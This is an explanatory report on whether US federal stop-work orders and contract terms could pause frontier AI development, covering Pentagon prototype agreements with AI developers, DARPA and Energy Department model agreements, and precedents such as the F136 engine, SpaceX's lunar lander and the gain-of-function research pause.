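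The contractor first takes its complaint to the office that stopped its work. An officer there has 60 days to decide the claim or, if it is large, to name a later date for deciding it. If the officer misses the deadline, the contractor may treat the claim as refused.

The contractor has 90 days from a decision to appeal to a board of contract appeals, or it can sue in the US Court of Federal Claims instead. Meanwhile it must keep performing the contract, so a developer could not withhold its work to put pressure on the agency. The process can be slow. All State resumed work in May 1994, and the Federal Circuit did not rule until 1998.

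A contractor currently has one year to submit a termination settlement proposal, but the FAR Council proposed in June 2026 to cut this to 90 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Proposes Shorter Deadlines for Contractors to Submit Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) warns that a contractor that neither submits a proposal nor requests an extension by the deadline would lose its right to appeal the settlement amount. A developer would have to separate the costs of the government project from those of its other work fairly quickly, which could be difficult if the same engineers and chips served both.

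The government pays no interest on a negotiated settlement, though it may pay interest if the contractor wins an appeal. If the contract allows partial payments, a contractor that needs money sooner can request them after submitting its proposal.

### How much an official can promise

The Antideficiency Act generally prohibits federal officials, including contracting officers, from committing or spending more than the available congressional appropriation. Agencies therefore obligate, or legally commit, a certain amount to a contract. This amount is often far less than the ceiling they announce, because they may add money in stages.

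Some contracts contain a limitation-of-funds clause. The contractor works until it reaches the funded amount. According to King & Spalding, it then has no duty to continue unless the agency adds funds. If it continues anyway, it does so at its own risk.

Suppose an agency announces an AI research contract worth up to $100 million but has obligated only $5 million, of which $1 million remains. A stop-work order then adds $3 million to the developer's costs. Under a limitation-of-funds clause, the developer could count on only the remaining $1 million, despite the $100 million ceiling. The contracting officer would have to find another $2 million before promising to cover the rest.

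Agencies generally also have to set aside money for the possible cost of terminating a contract, which leaves less for the work itself. A promise to pay a developer generously for a pause would create a similar problem, because the agency would have to reserve money for a pause that might never happen.

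## What have AI developers signed since 2024?

AI developers have signed testing arrangements, partnerships with defense contractors, prototype agreements and deals to run their models on classified military networks. It is unknown whether any of these lets the government order a temporary stop, because published accounts mostly describe the work and the government has withheld much of the agreements' text.

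The table lists the main agreements. Most of the amounts come from HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract records.

| Date | Parties | Legal form | Ceiling | Obligated funds | Work | Known stop or termination terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Anthropic, Energy Department | Collaboration | – | – | Evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment | None known |
| November 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir | Private partnership | – | – | Supplying Claude models for intelligence and defense work | None known |
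| 2025 | Anthropic, General Services Administration | Purchase contract ("OneGov") | – | – | Access to Claude for federal agencies | Agency terminated it in February 2026 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI, Pentagon | Prototype other transaction agreement | $200 million | $1,999,998, later $1,999,999 | AI prototypes for military and office use | None known |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the Pentagon | Prototype other transaction agreements | $200 million each | $1,999,998 each | Same as OpenAI | None known |
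| October 2025 | OpenAI, US Cyber Command | Prototype other transaction agreement | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | "AI platform training" | None known |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Pentagon | Amendment to the June 2025 agreement | – | No new money on record by March 31 | Running models on classified networks | OpenAI says it can terminate if the government breaks the terms |
| May 2026 | Eight companies, each with the Pentagon | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Running AI on classified networks | Not disclosed |

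### Testing, partnerships and ordinary purchases

In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against the Pentagon and other agencies, Anthropic says it joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, where it worked with officials on safety research and ways to evaluate models. It also says that in 2024 it became the first frontier developer to help the Department of Energy evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. Officials could learn a lot about a model this way, but the complaint doesn't mention any government-funded development work that the government could have stopped.

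Other defense contractors have built Anthropic's Claude models into classified systems at the Pentagon and elsewhere. Anthropic announced one such partnership, with the data company Palantir, in November 2024. To stop work under an arrangement like this, an agency would send the order to the contractor it had hired. The order would affect Anthropic only through its agreement with that contractor, and any compensation would have to come under the same agreement.

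The General Services Administration (GSA) added Claude and competing products to its list of approved vendors in 2025, and Anthropic had a contract under the agency's OneGov program. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA removed the company from its main purchasing schedule the same day, and a GSA official announced that the agency had terminated the OneGov contract. Even if the contract contained the stop-work clause, GSA had no reason to pause the work, because it wanted to end the relationship.

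### The four prototype agreements

Several frontier developers signed their first direct agreements with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025. OpenAI received one in June. On July 14, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement.

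The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the time of the award, and HigherGov's records show the same amount for Anthropic, Google and a fourth company, AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase is probably the entity through which xAI signed, since it received the fourth agreement in the series. Each company was therefore sure of only about 1 percent of the announced $200 million ceiling.

All four are fixed-amount agreements, and the records list them as exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards, the government's rules on how contractors assign costs to contracts. A developer working for a fixed amount may never have separated the government project's costs from those of its other work, which would complicate any payment for a pause based on allocable costs. A stop-work right in one of these agreements would therefore need its own way of calculating the payment.

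The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is the best public account of the work. The news site sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages of documents on the four deals. The government had heavily redacted many of the documents.

The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from combat to logistics and to advise the Pentagon. All four give feedback on its plans for adopting frontier AI and brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. In return, they can receive test data for military uses and briefings on military operations and threats. Engineers and policy experts from each company join Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. Google also agreed to brief officials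 on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on using it responsibly.

The agreements also mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The phrase could mean anything from adjusting a finished model to training it further, and a stop-work order would affect these two kinds of work very differently.

Under another task, the companies agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". An official who read such a forecast might learn of a danger early enough to ask for a pause.

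Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to relying on these forecasts. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and that independent assessments would serve the public better. Her objection would be stronger if a forecast could lead to a stop-work order, because the company would supply the evidence for halting its own work.

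### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's agreement, number HQ0883-25-9-0012, is the best documented of the four. The Pentagon awarded it in June 2025 and expected OpenAI to finish in July 2026. The Pentagon later moved the end date from June 15, 2026, to June 15, 2027, and raised the obligated amount by one dollar, to $1,999,999.

HigherGov's record still listed no more than $2 million when it was last modified on March 31, 2026, a month after OpenAI agreed to run its models on classified networks. Either the Pentagon is paying for the classified work in some other way, or it had not reported the money by that date.

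OpenAI has a larger sum on record from US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyberspace operations. HigherGov lists a one-year agreement that began in October 2025 and is worth $3.5 million, all obligated at once. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, called it the company's largest public payout from the federal government.

The record describes the work only as "AI platform training". OpenAI was probably teaching staff to use its products rather than training a model, because the government filed the agreement under a code for education and training services. If so, a stop-work order would have canceled some classes without pausing any model training.

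### The dispute over modification P00003

The Pentagon and OpenAI have changed their main agreement several times. A dispute arose over whether one of the released documents, modification P00003, was the text they had signed.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the document required OpenAI to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". It defined these as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. Both sides signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version called P00003.

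OpenAI denies that it ever accepted the wording on refusals. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the released document appeared to be an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

The government changed its account of whether the released P00003 was the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase "minimal refusal rates" does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

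The signed page from February 6 shows that the two sides agreed to P00003, but it doesn't prove which text they agreed to. OpenAI and the Pentagon now give the same account, but both would have reason to disown an embarrassing phrase. When The Intercept published its article in September 2026, the government had not released the version it considers correct.

The same problem would affect a search for a stop-work right. If the government released a draft by mistake, the signed agreement might add or omit such a clause. Anyone relying on the clause would need the signed text with all its modifications.

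### What is known about stopping the work

The Intercept's articles mention no terms on stopping or suspending the work, terminating the agreements, or paying the companies after a halt. The government also redacted the descriptions of tasks added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It is therefore unknown whether any of the four agreements contains a stop-work right.

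A version of OpenAI's agreement dated February 27, 2026, has a section called "System Oversight" that the government redacted in full. The section might let someone suspend the system, or it might only assign people to monitor it. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but they do not include those companies' agreements for classified networks.

OpenAI has published some of the February terms. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, subject to limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, keeps control of its safety measures and can update the software that checks for forbidden uses. Its engineers work alongside military staff.

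These terms give the company some power to restrict the service, but OpenAI's account does not mention a government right to halt the work. OpenAI also wrote that it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract". This is the only right to stop that either side has described publicly. OpenAI could use it to respond to misuse by the Pentagon, but an official worried about OpenAI could not use it to halt the work.

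### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks. The morning's press release named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and the Pentagon added Oracle later that day, which is why some early reports mentioned seven companies and later ones eight (Breaking Defense, 2026). The current version of the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names all eight. xAI is included under SpaceX, which now owns it. Anthropic is not on the list because it had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

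Several of these companies mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so a stop-work order to one of them could affect AI work even if the developer received no order. If the Pentagon told a cloud company to stop hosting a model on a classified network, military users would lose access to the model, but the developer could still train and sell it elsewhere.

The Pentagon has published very little about the terms. Oracle (2026) said only that its agreement allowed "lawful use" of its AI on classified networks. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond a similar phrase. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, an explanation of any differences between them, and a comparison with a deal xAI reached in February.

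Warren's questions were about surveillance, autonomous weapons and the choice of companies. She did not ask whether the Pentagon could order a company to stop work or what it would have to pay, although the full text would show both.

### Why the FAR clause does not apply automatically

Other transaction agreements are legally binding, but they are exempt from some of the regulations on traditional contracts, as Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* notes in describing Anthropic's award. An agency that signs one therefore doesn't get the FAR's stop-work clause, though it can negotiate an equivalent.

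The Department of Energy wrote its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) for the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses AI to speed up science. The samples explicitly limit the applicable terms to those written into the agreement and those that law or regulation prescribes for other transactions.

A court would have little reason to read a missing stop-work clause into such an agreement, since the clause is optional even in an ordinary contract. The government's lawyers would have to argue that the parties had implicitly accepted a term they could have included but didn't.

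The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the Pentagon. When it pays a large company's costs under a small research contract, its usual terms include the stop-work clause for cost-reimbursement work, along with the FAR's clauses on termination and on the limits of available funds. DARPA's model agreement for other transactions, by contrast, has articles on payment, patents, data and disputes, but none on stopping work temporarily.

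### How DARPA's model agreement handles a halt

DARPA's *Other Transaction for Prototypes* lets the agency terminate the agreement after consulting the company and then sending written notice. The company can ask to leave with 60 days' notice, but DARPA may refuse. The company's right is weaker than the one OpenAI described, although OpenAI was talking about a case where the government had broken the terms.

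A termination could end work quickly, because the model agreement sets no minimum period for the consultation. But it would be a poor substitute for a pause, because the two sides would need a new agreement to start again. If DARPA needed a month to study a worrying test result, it would have to end the whole project or persuade the company to stop voluntarily.

The payment terms also differ from the FAR clause's. DARPA pays a fixed sum for each milestone after an official has checked that the company completed it. If the company agreed to stop for 90 days and then finished the milestone, it would receive the same sum, however much the delay had cost. DARPA would owe more only if it signed a revised schedule of milestones and payments.

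After a termination, DARPA and the company should negotiate a "reasonable and timely adjustment", which can cover commitments that the company cannot cancel. For an AI developer, these might include computing capacity it had reserved for the project. But DARPA never has to pay more than it has obligated to the agreement. The agreement also excludes lost profits and other indirect losses, and limits damages to the amount DARPA had already paid out when the dispute arose.

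Suppose DARPA signed an agreement worth up to $50 million, and had obligated $5 million and paid $1 million when a dispute over a halt arose. The developer could claim no more than $1 million in damages, even if it could prove direct losses of $4 million. If the dispute arose before the first payment, the limit would be zero. A negotiated adjustment might give the developer more, but together with the earlier payments it could not exceed $5 million.

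If the two sides can't agree, the company generally has three months to raise a dispute in writing, compared with six years for a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. Senior executives from both sides then try to reach a joint decision. If they fail, DARPA's deputy director or a delegate decides, and that decision is final as far as the law allows. A company could dislike this, since the agency that stopped its work would also decide how much to pay the company.

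### How the Genesis Mission sample handles a halt

The Energy Department's sample has a scientific purpose, but it is also relevant to frontier AI because one of its listed aims is to develop and use "self-improving AI models". Automated AI research was the main worry of the employees who asked the government for tools to slow AI. An agreement based on this sample could lead the government to fund the kind of work it might later want to stop.

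The sample has two versions, one for milestone payments and one for cost reimbursement. The milestone version includes no general right to order a temporary stop, but several of its terms could slow or end a project.

The most useful provision for a pause is a review after six months, when the department decides whether the project should continue. The department must also approve each milestone before it authorizes and funds the next. An official could check new test results at these points before releasing more money. A danger that appeared between reviews would be harder to deal with.

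If the department finds a security risk involving foreign influence, it can also exclude a person or organization from the project, limit access to data, increase monitoring or change the scope of the work. The company cannot appeal the decision. These powers would help if a hostile government were trying to obtain a model, but they would not clearly cover a model that was dangerous for some other reason.

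Another article allows "temporary intervention in unusual circumstances" to correct deficiencies that develop during a project. A developer would have good reason to doubt that this commits it to stop work on request, because the phrase appears in a list of routine oversight activities, next to site visits and technical assistance, and the article includes no time limit or provision for payment. A government lawyer might still argue that the phrase covers a safety pause, which would be somewhat plausible if a model failed a safety test that the project required it to pass.

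Either side can end the agreement without giving a reason, but only with 30 days' written notice. An agency that discovered an urgent danger would have to wait a month for the agreement to end, unless the company agreed to stop sooner. Under the FAR clause, the company would have to stop as soon as it received a stop-work order.

The company might also receive very little. The department can pay a share of the unfinished milestone's price, based on the effort since the last payment. For a half-complete $4 million milestone, this might be $2 million. But the official in charge decides whether to pay a share at all, and a separate paragraph lets the department withhold any money it has not yet paid. The sample rules out compensation for lost profits and for expenses caused by the early termination. A cautious developer would do better under an ordinary FAR contract.

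### How an agency could add a stop-work right

Nothing in these samples prevents the parties from adding a right to pause. DARPA invites companies to propose changes to its model agreement and explain their reasons, and it expects the final terms to vary between awards. A developer that wanted to be sure of payment during a halt could propose a stop-work article.

An agency can add the article most easily before signing. Both samples require the company's consent to any substantial change afterwards, so an agency that became worried about a model could not insert a stop-work right on its own. It could offer something in return, such as more money or a later deadline. Only about $2 million was obligated to each of the 2025 prototype agreements, so a modest increase would be large compared with that amount, but probably not compared with what a pause might cost the company.

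According to Anthropic's complaint, Hegseth gave Pentagon officials 180 days in a January 2026 memorandum to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. A similar instruction could require a stop-work article. Anthropic refused to accept the lawful-use terms without exceptions, so a developer might also resist a stop-work article, though a paid pause would give it less reason to object.

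The existing prototype agreements run until mid-2027, and their renewal or replacement would be a natural time to negotiate. DARPA's model also allows a follow-on production agreement after a successful prototype, which can be an ordinary contract. In that case, the contracting officer could include the FAR's stop-work clause without drafting a new one.

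## Would such an order stop the training of a frontier model?

A stop-work order would not normally stop the training of a frontier model, because the standard clause, *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order*, covers only "the work called for by this contract". Developers pay for their main training runs themselves, and none of the federal agreements made public so far appears to call for such a run.

Whether a stop-work order would apply to a particular activity depends on what the agency bought, even if the same people and computers also do the company's other work.

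### Four kinds of work

An order would clearly cover a model that a developer is building for one agency. For example, an agency might pay for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialized set of data, such as old intelligence reports. The contracting officer could stop that training run halfway. But the developer could go on selling the existing model and improving it for everyone else, so the order would not help much if officials were worried about what the existing model could do.

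A government lawyer might argue that the refinement of "frontier AI models" in the Pentagon's 2025 agreements covers the developer's main model. The developer would reply that the Pentagon had ordered only refinement for military users. The price supports the developer's reading, since nobody could train a frontier model for the $2 million the Pentagon obligated to each agreement. According to *HQ08832590012*, HigherGov's record of OpenAI's agreement, OpenAI does the work mainly in the Washington area, which suggests engineers working with officials rather than a large training run.

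An order would also cover engineers whom a developer has placed with an agency. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that under the 2025 agreements engineers are "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon. A contracting officer could stop that work for 90 days, but the engineers would still be employed by the company, which would probably move them to other projects. If one of those projects was its next model, the order would slightly speed up the training that officials were worried about.

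If the agency has bought access to a commercial model, an order could interrupt only the agency's own service. The developer could then use the computing capacity that had been serving the agency for training. Anthropic has been so short of capacity that it rents some at short notice, at much higher prices than in its long-term deals.

A stop-work order can't stop a training run that the developer finances privately, even if the agency plans to use the resulting model. An agency that has ordered trucks can tell the manufacturer to stop building them, but it can't stop the manufacturer from designing next year's engine. The order probably couldn't stop training even if the contract promised the agency access to the developer's next model on its release day. The contracting officer could suspend the delivery, but the agency would have bought access to a finished product rather than the work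 of training it.

### How the contracts compare with the companies' spending

The federal agreements are tiny compared with the developers' own budgets. Anthropic's figures in the table come from its filing to sell shares to the public, as reported by Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's costs come from *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article by capefearadvisors that relies on Ed Zitron's reporting, which the Financial Times verified.

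| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Obligated to OpenAI's main Pentagon agreement | $2 million |
| Announced ceiling of each 2025 prototype agreement | $200 million |
| Anthropic's short-term computing, third quarter of 2026 | $5.0 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic's operating expenses, third quarter of 2026 | $17.5 billion |
| OpenAI's costs, all of 2025 | $34 billion |
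| Anthropic's future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure | $895.4 billion |

In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $2 million about every 16 minutes. The full $200 million ceiling, which the Pentagon could have spread over two years, equals just over a day of that revenue. OpenAI's two agreements on record, with the Pentagon and US Cyber Command, total about $5.5 million, or roughly 85 minutes of its 2025 costs. Public records may leave out payments for classified work, but those payments would have to be very large to change this comparison.

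A small contract gives the government little legal reach because it buys little work. If an engineer costs a company $500,000 a year, $2 million pays for two engineers for two years. A stop-work order could take those two off the project while thousands of their colleagues kept working.

The contract also gives the government little financial leverage. Officials might hint that a developer will lose its contract unless it pauses its own training too, but the developer would be giving up weeks of progress to keep a contract worth a few minutes of its revenue.

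Anthropic lost much more than one contract to the government-wide ban on its technology in February 2026, but its revenue still grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Revenue might have grown faster without the ban, but losing federal business didn't force the company to slow down.

### The F136 jet engine

A contractor with enough money can sometimes continue even work the government has stopped. General Electric and Rolls-Royce did this in 2011 with the F136, a jet engine for the F-35 fighter.

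Pratt & Whitney was already developing the main engine for the F-35. Congress had required a second engine, the F136, since the 1990s so that two suppliers could compete, and had provided about $2.5 billion for it by 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*. Successive administrations tried to cancel the F136 from the 2007 budget onward, but Congress kept restoring the money. In October 2010, the head of the Air Force, General Norton Schwartz, said that if the companies were so confident in their engine, it would be nice if they put more of their own money into it.

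On March 24, 2011, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, Ashton Carter, told the contracting officer to issue a stop-work order for the F136 engine. The order ended spending of $1 million a day, according to a Pentagon statement quoted in Liang's *Killing The F136* (2011). It was meant to last while Congress settled that year's budget. A Pentagon spokeswoman said the order would run for 90 days and did not terminate the contract, Fox Business reported in *GE Funds F-35 Engine Despite Stop-Work Order*.

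GE (2011) acknowledged that the contract had a stop-work clause but announced that it would fund the program with its own money during the 90 days, "consistent with the stop work directive". On this reading, the order stopped the companies from working for the government but let them do the same engineering at their own expense. The reading is debatable because the engineers would be working on the engine that the contract called for. If it is right, an AI developer could keep building even a government-specific model during a stop, as long as it didn't charge the agency and had the right to use the agency's data.

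On April 15, President Obama signed a budget with no money for the F136. The Pentagon terminated the contract on April 25, 32 days into the 90-day stop-work order. By then, GE and Rolls-Royce were already reducing the team to about 100 people.

Even so, the companies offered to pay all the development costs until the end of September 2012, according to GE's *Fighter Engine Team Funds JSF Engine Through FY 2012* (2011). A GE spokesman said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On Their Own Dime* that they expected to spend more than $100 million. Spread evenly from May 2011, $100 million would have been about $200,000 a day, or a fifth of what the government had been spending. Private money could therefore keep the work going, but much more slowly.

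The offer also depended on access to the engines, components and test facilities. Taxpayers had paid for much of this equipment, and after the termination the Pentagon ordered the companies to return the engines and tooling. The House passed a bill in May that would have let them continue research on the engine at their own expense. But on December 2, the companies announced in their *GE/Rolls-Royce Joint Press Statement* (2011) that they were ending the work, with the engine almost 80 percent complete. They blamed uncertainty about when the F-35 would be developed and produced.

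The companies kept the project going for about eight months after the stop-work order. They had no obvious customer for the engine apart from the F-35 program, and the Pentagon controlled much of the equipment they needed. A frontier AI developer has neither problem. Anthropic, for example, has more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, and it gets its computing from private suppliers.

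### SpaceX's lunar lander

In 2021, SpaceX was in a position more like an AI developer's. It was already developing its Starship rocket with its own money when NASA hired it to turn Starship into a lunar lander for astronauts.

NASA awarded SpaceX the Moon contract, worth about $2.9 billion, in April 2021. On April 26, two losing bidders, Blue Origin and Dynetics, protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputes over federal contract awards. NASA then told SpaceX to stop work until the GAO decided. *NASA tells SpaceX to halt lunar lander work pending contract challenges* (Johnson, 2021) reported on April 30 that the halt covered only work specifically related to the contract.

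SpaceX had planned its Starship test flights before it won the contract. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Suspends HLS Contract With SpaceX* therefore predicted that the order might not affect them much and that the next flight would come very soon.

The GAO rejected both protests on July 30, according to NASA. Four days later, SpaceX moved its first full-size Super Heavy, a 230-foot booster with 29 engines, to the launch site in Texas. On August 6, it placed a Starship on top. The company must have done much of the work on this rocket during the three-month stop. Klotz and Carreau (2021) wrote in Aviation Week that SpaceX had continued Starship's rapid development "at its own expense".

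Blue Origin sued in mid-August, and NASA paused the contract again. This time the agency did so voluntarily, in return for a faster court schedule, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA “Pauses” HLS Contract With SpaceX*. The second pause was due to last from August 19 to November 1. SpaceNews reported that the US Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case on November 4, allowing NASA and SpaceX to resume work under the contract.

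The stops seem to have hurt NASA more than SpaceX. A few days after the ruling, NASA moved its target for landing astronauts on the Moon from 2024 to 2025 at the earliest. The Space Review called the litigation the obvious source of the delay. Another source was the new spacesuits, which NASA's inspector general had already warned would not be ready until April 2025 at the earliest.

The case shows how little a contract stop affects a product that the company is developing anyway. But both stops were a response to the bid protest and the lawsuit that followed it. NASA wanted the lander and had no wish to hold back Starship, so the case doesn't show what would happen if an agency tried hard to stop a company's private work.

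### How an order might reach further

If the government paid for a training run directly, the training would be part of the work called for by the contract, and an order could stop it. The Energy Department's interest in "self-improving AI models" under the Genesis Mission suggests it might fund such work, but its sample agreement is very different from a contract to train a frontier model.

The cost makes such a contract unlikely. Just the short-term computing that Anthropic used in one quarter would cost $5 billion, about 2,500 times what the Pentagon obligated to each 2025 agreement. An agency could instead pay part of the cost, as NASA did with SpaceX. But a developer already paying most of the cost could probably cover the agency's share during a stop, as GE did when it took over the whole cost of its engine.

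It might be more practical for the government to supply the computing or the building. An agency that owned the chips could turn them off no matter how much the developer was willing to spend. The F136 engine program is the best evidence for this, because GE and Rolls-Royce could not continue for long without government equipment. The national laboratories, which have some of the government's largest computers, already work under stop-work clauses, such as Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Section F.3*.

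Suppose a developer trained a model on a supercomputer at a national laboratory. The Energy Department could order the contractor that runs the laboratory to stop supporting the project. The developer might then move the partly trained model to a private data center and continue training there, unless its agreement with the laboratory prevented this. Frontier developers also currently have little need for government computers. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud service alone and is building its own dedicated infrastructure.

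A developer might also pause more than the order required to stay on good terms with the government. Federal agencies keep records of how well contractors perform and consult those records when awarding new work. Trope suggests in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that this concern may have been one reason why Google kept working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, after more than 3,000 employees asked it to cancel.

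Those records give an agency more influence over contract work than over a company's private research. A developer that promptly stopped the government's project would have done what the contract required, and an agency would find it hard to justify rating it badly for continuing its own training. A company can also evidently disappoint the Pentagon without losing all its business there. Google chose not to seek more work on Maven when its contract ended, but it won several other defense and intelligence contracts over the next three years.

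Fear of a public dispute could have more effect. Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 filing that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A stop-work order that mentioned a safety problem could also worry customers, even if the contract was small. However, companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, and Anthropic's sales grew quickly during the dispute.

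The clearest example of a developer going further than an order required is from June 2026. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, the company took both offline for everyone. It may have had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. The directive was also a regulation, and ignoring a regulation is much riskier than continuing private work that a contract does not cover. Withdrawing two finished products is also a smaller sacrifice than halting the training of their successors.

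OpenAI's delay of GPT 5.6 is better evidence of voluntary cooperation, because the company acted on a request. But this was also a delay to a release, and a developer can keep training its next model while it waits for permission to sell the last one. Anthropic lost its federal business after refusing the Pentagon's terms on military use, which suggests that some developers would rather lose a contract than change a policy they care about. These developers might agree to a wider pause if they shared the government's concern about safety, but then they would have a reason to stop even without an order.

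## What happened when earlier work was stopped by order?

Contractors and researchers have halted government-funded work within days of an order, but restarting it has often taken much longer than 90 days, and the government has not always paid promptly. The table compares a pause on risky virus research, a safety shutdown at a nuclear weapons laboratory and a freeze on foreign aid.

| | Virus research, 2014–2017 | Los Alamos, 2004–2005 | Foreign aid, 2025 |
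|---|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Orders to contractors; funding limits and a requested pause for grantees | Order by the laboratory's own director | Executive order, then stop-work orders, suspensions and terminations |
| Scope | 21 projects | Almost the whole laboratory | Contracts and grants for foreign aid |
| Length | 38 months | Up to 10 months | Often ended in termination |
| Cost | Unknown | Between $121 million and $370 million | Unknown |
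| Who paid | No compensation announced | The government, apart from a disputed $14.3 million | Still in dispute in 2026 |
| How it ended | New rules for reviewing research | Safety reviews of each activity | Dismantling of the main aid agency |

### The pause on virus research

On October 17, 2014, the Obama administration paused federal funding for some "gain-of-function" experiments, in which scientists alter a virus or other organism to give it new or stronger abilities. Accidents at federal laboratories that year had led officials to reconsider the risks. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the respiratory system.

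The legal effect of the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research depended on how the government funded a project. An agency buys research through a contract, whereas a grant supports research that a scientist has proposed. The Department of Health and Human Services' *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) says that contract-funded work "has been stopped", while grant-funded work was "subject to a voluntary pause". The Congressional Research Service also wrote that agencies had directed their contractors to stop the work. Neither source names the clause that the agencies relied on, but the FAR's stop-work clause is the most likely candidate.

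The pause was not entirely voluntary for grantees. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, announced in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* that it would provide no new or continuation funding for the affected research. Scientists could keep spending existing grants but could not expect money for the next stage.

The government also asked researchers without federal funding to pause, but it had no contract or grant to use as leverage. A frontier AI developer that pays for its own training would be in the same position.

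The first letters, sent on October 21, applied to 18 projects at 14 institutions and caused confusion almost immediately. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told a federal advisory board that her "cease-work order" also covered surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation, KBIA (2014) reported. Public health officials need that surveillance to spot dangerous new strains.

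Officials had not intended to stop it. Within about five weeks, they had sent clarifications to everyone who received the original letters, according to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014), from the same advisory board's next discussion. A hastily written order to an AI developer could similarly stop the tests that would show whether a model is dangerous.

### Which virus projects could continue

NIH reviewed the projects one by one. A program officer reviewed each project first, then an internal committee, then the office of the director of NIH's infectious disease institute. The head of NIH made the final decision. Grantees had about 90 days to submit material on their experiments, so the review alone could take as long as a stop-work order.

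A project covered by the pause could continue only if the head of the funding agency determined in writing that it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The first exceptions discussed were for animal models of MERS and SARS, which scientists use to develop treatments and vaccines.

The number of affected projects eventually rose to 21. NIH let ten of them continue, which left eight flu projects and three MERS projects stopped. Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher at Vanderbilt University, told the board that the impact on the affected laboratories was significant.

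Officials were still finding possible cases 19 months after the pause began. In May 2016, NIH (2016) told EcoHealth Alliance, a research nonprofit in New York, that one of its grants might include work subject to the pause. The agency had noticed this in the group's latest progress report. An agency that stopped part of an AI developer's work would need to check much more often, because a developer can train and release a new model in less than 19 months.

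The government planned to spend 12 months on a new policy but took 38. NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, when the health department issued a framework for reviewing gain-of-function research, as NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* explains. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* also reports that 21 projects had been paused. When the pause ended, officials still had not decided what to do about a handful of the halted flu and MERS studies, according to UW–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*.

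The pause lasted until the government adopted a policy, so the scientists had no end date to plan around, and the officials lost nothing by delaying.

The health department's guidance does not mention compensation, and the total cost of the pause is unknown. NIH offered to discuss redirecting proposed research to experiments outside the pause, which would have kept some staff employed. If their contracts contained the stop-work clause, the contractors had a better legal position than the grantees because they could have claimed an adjustment.

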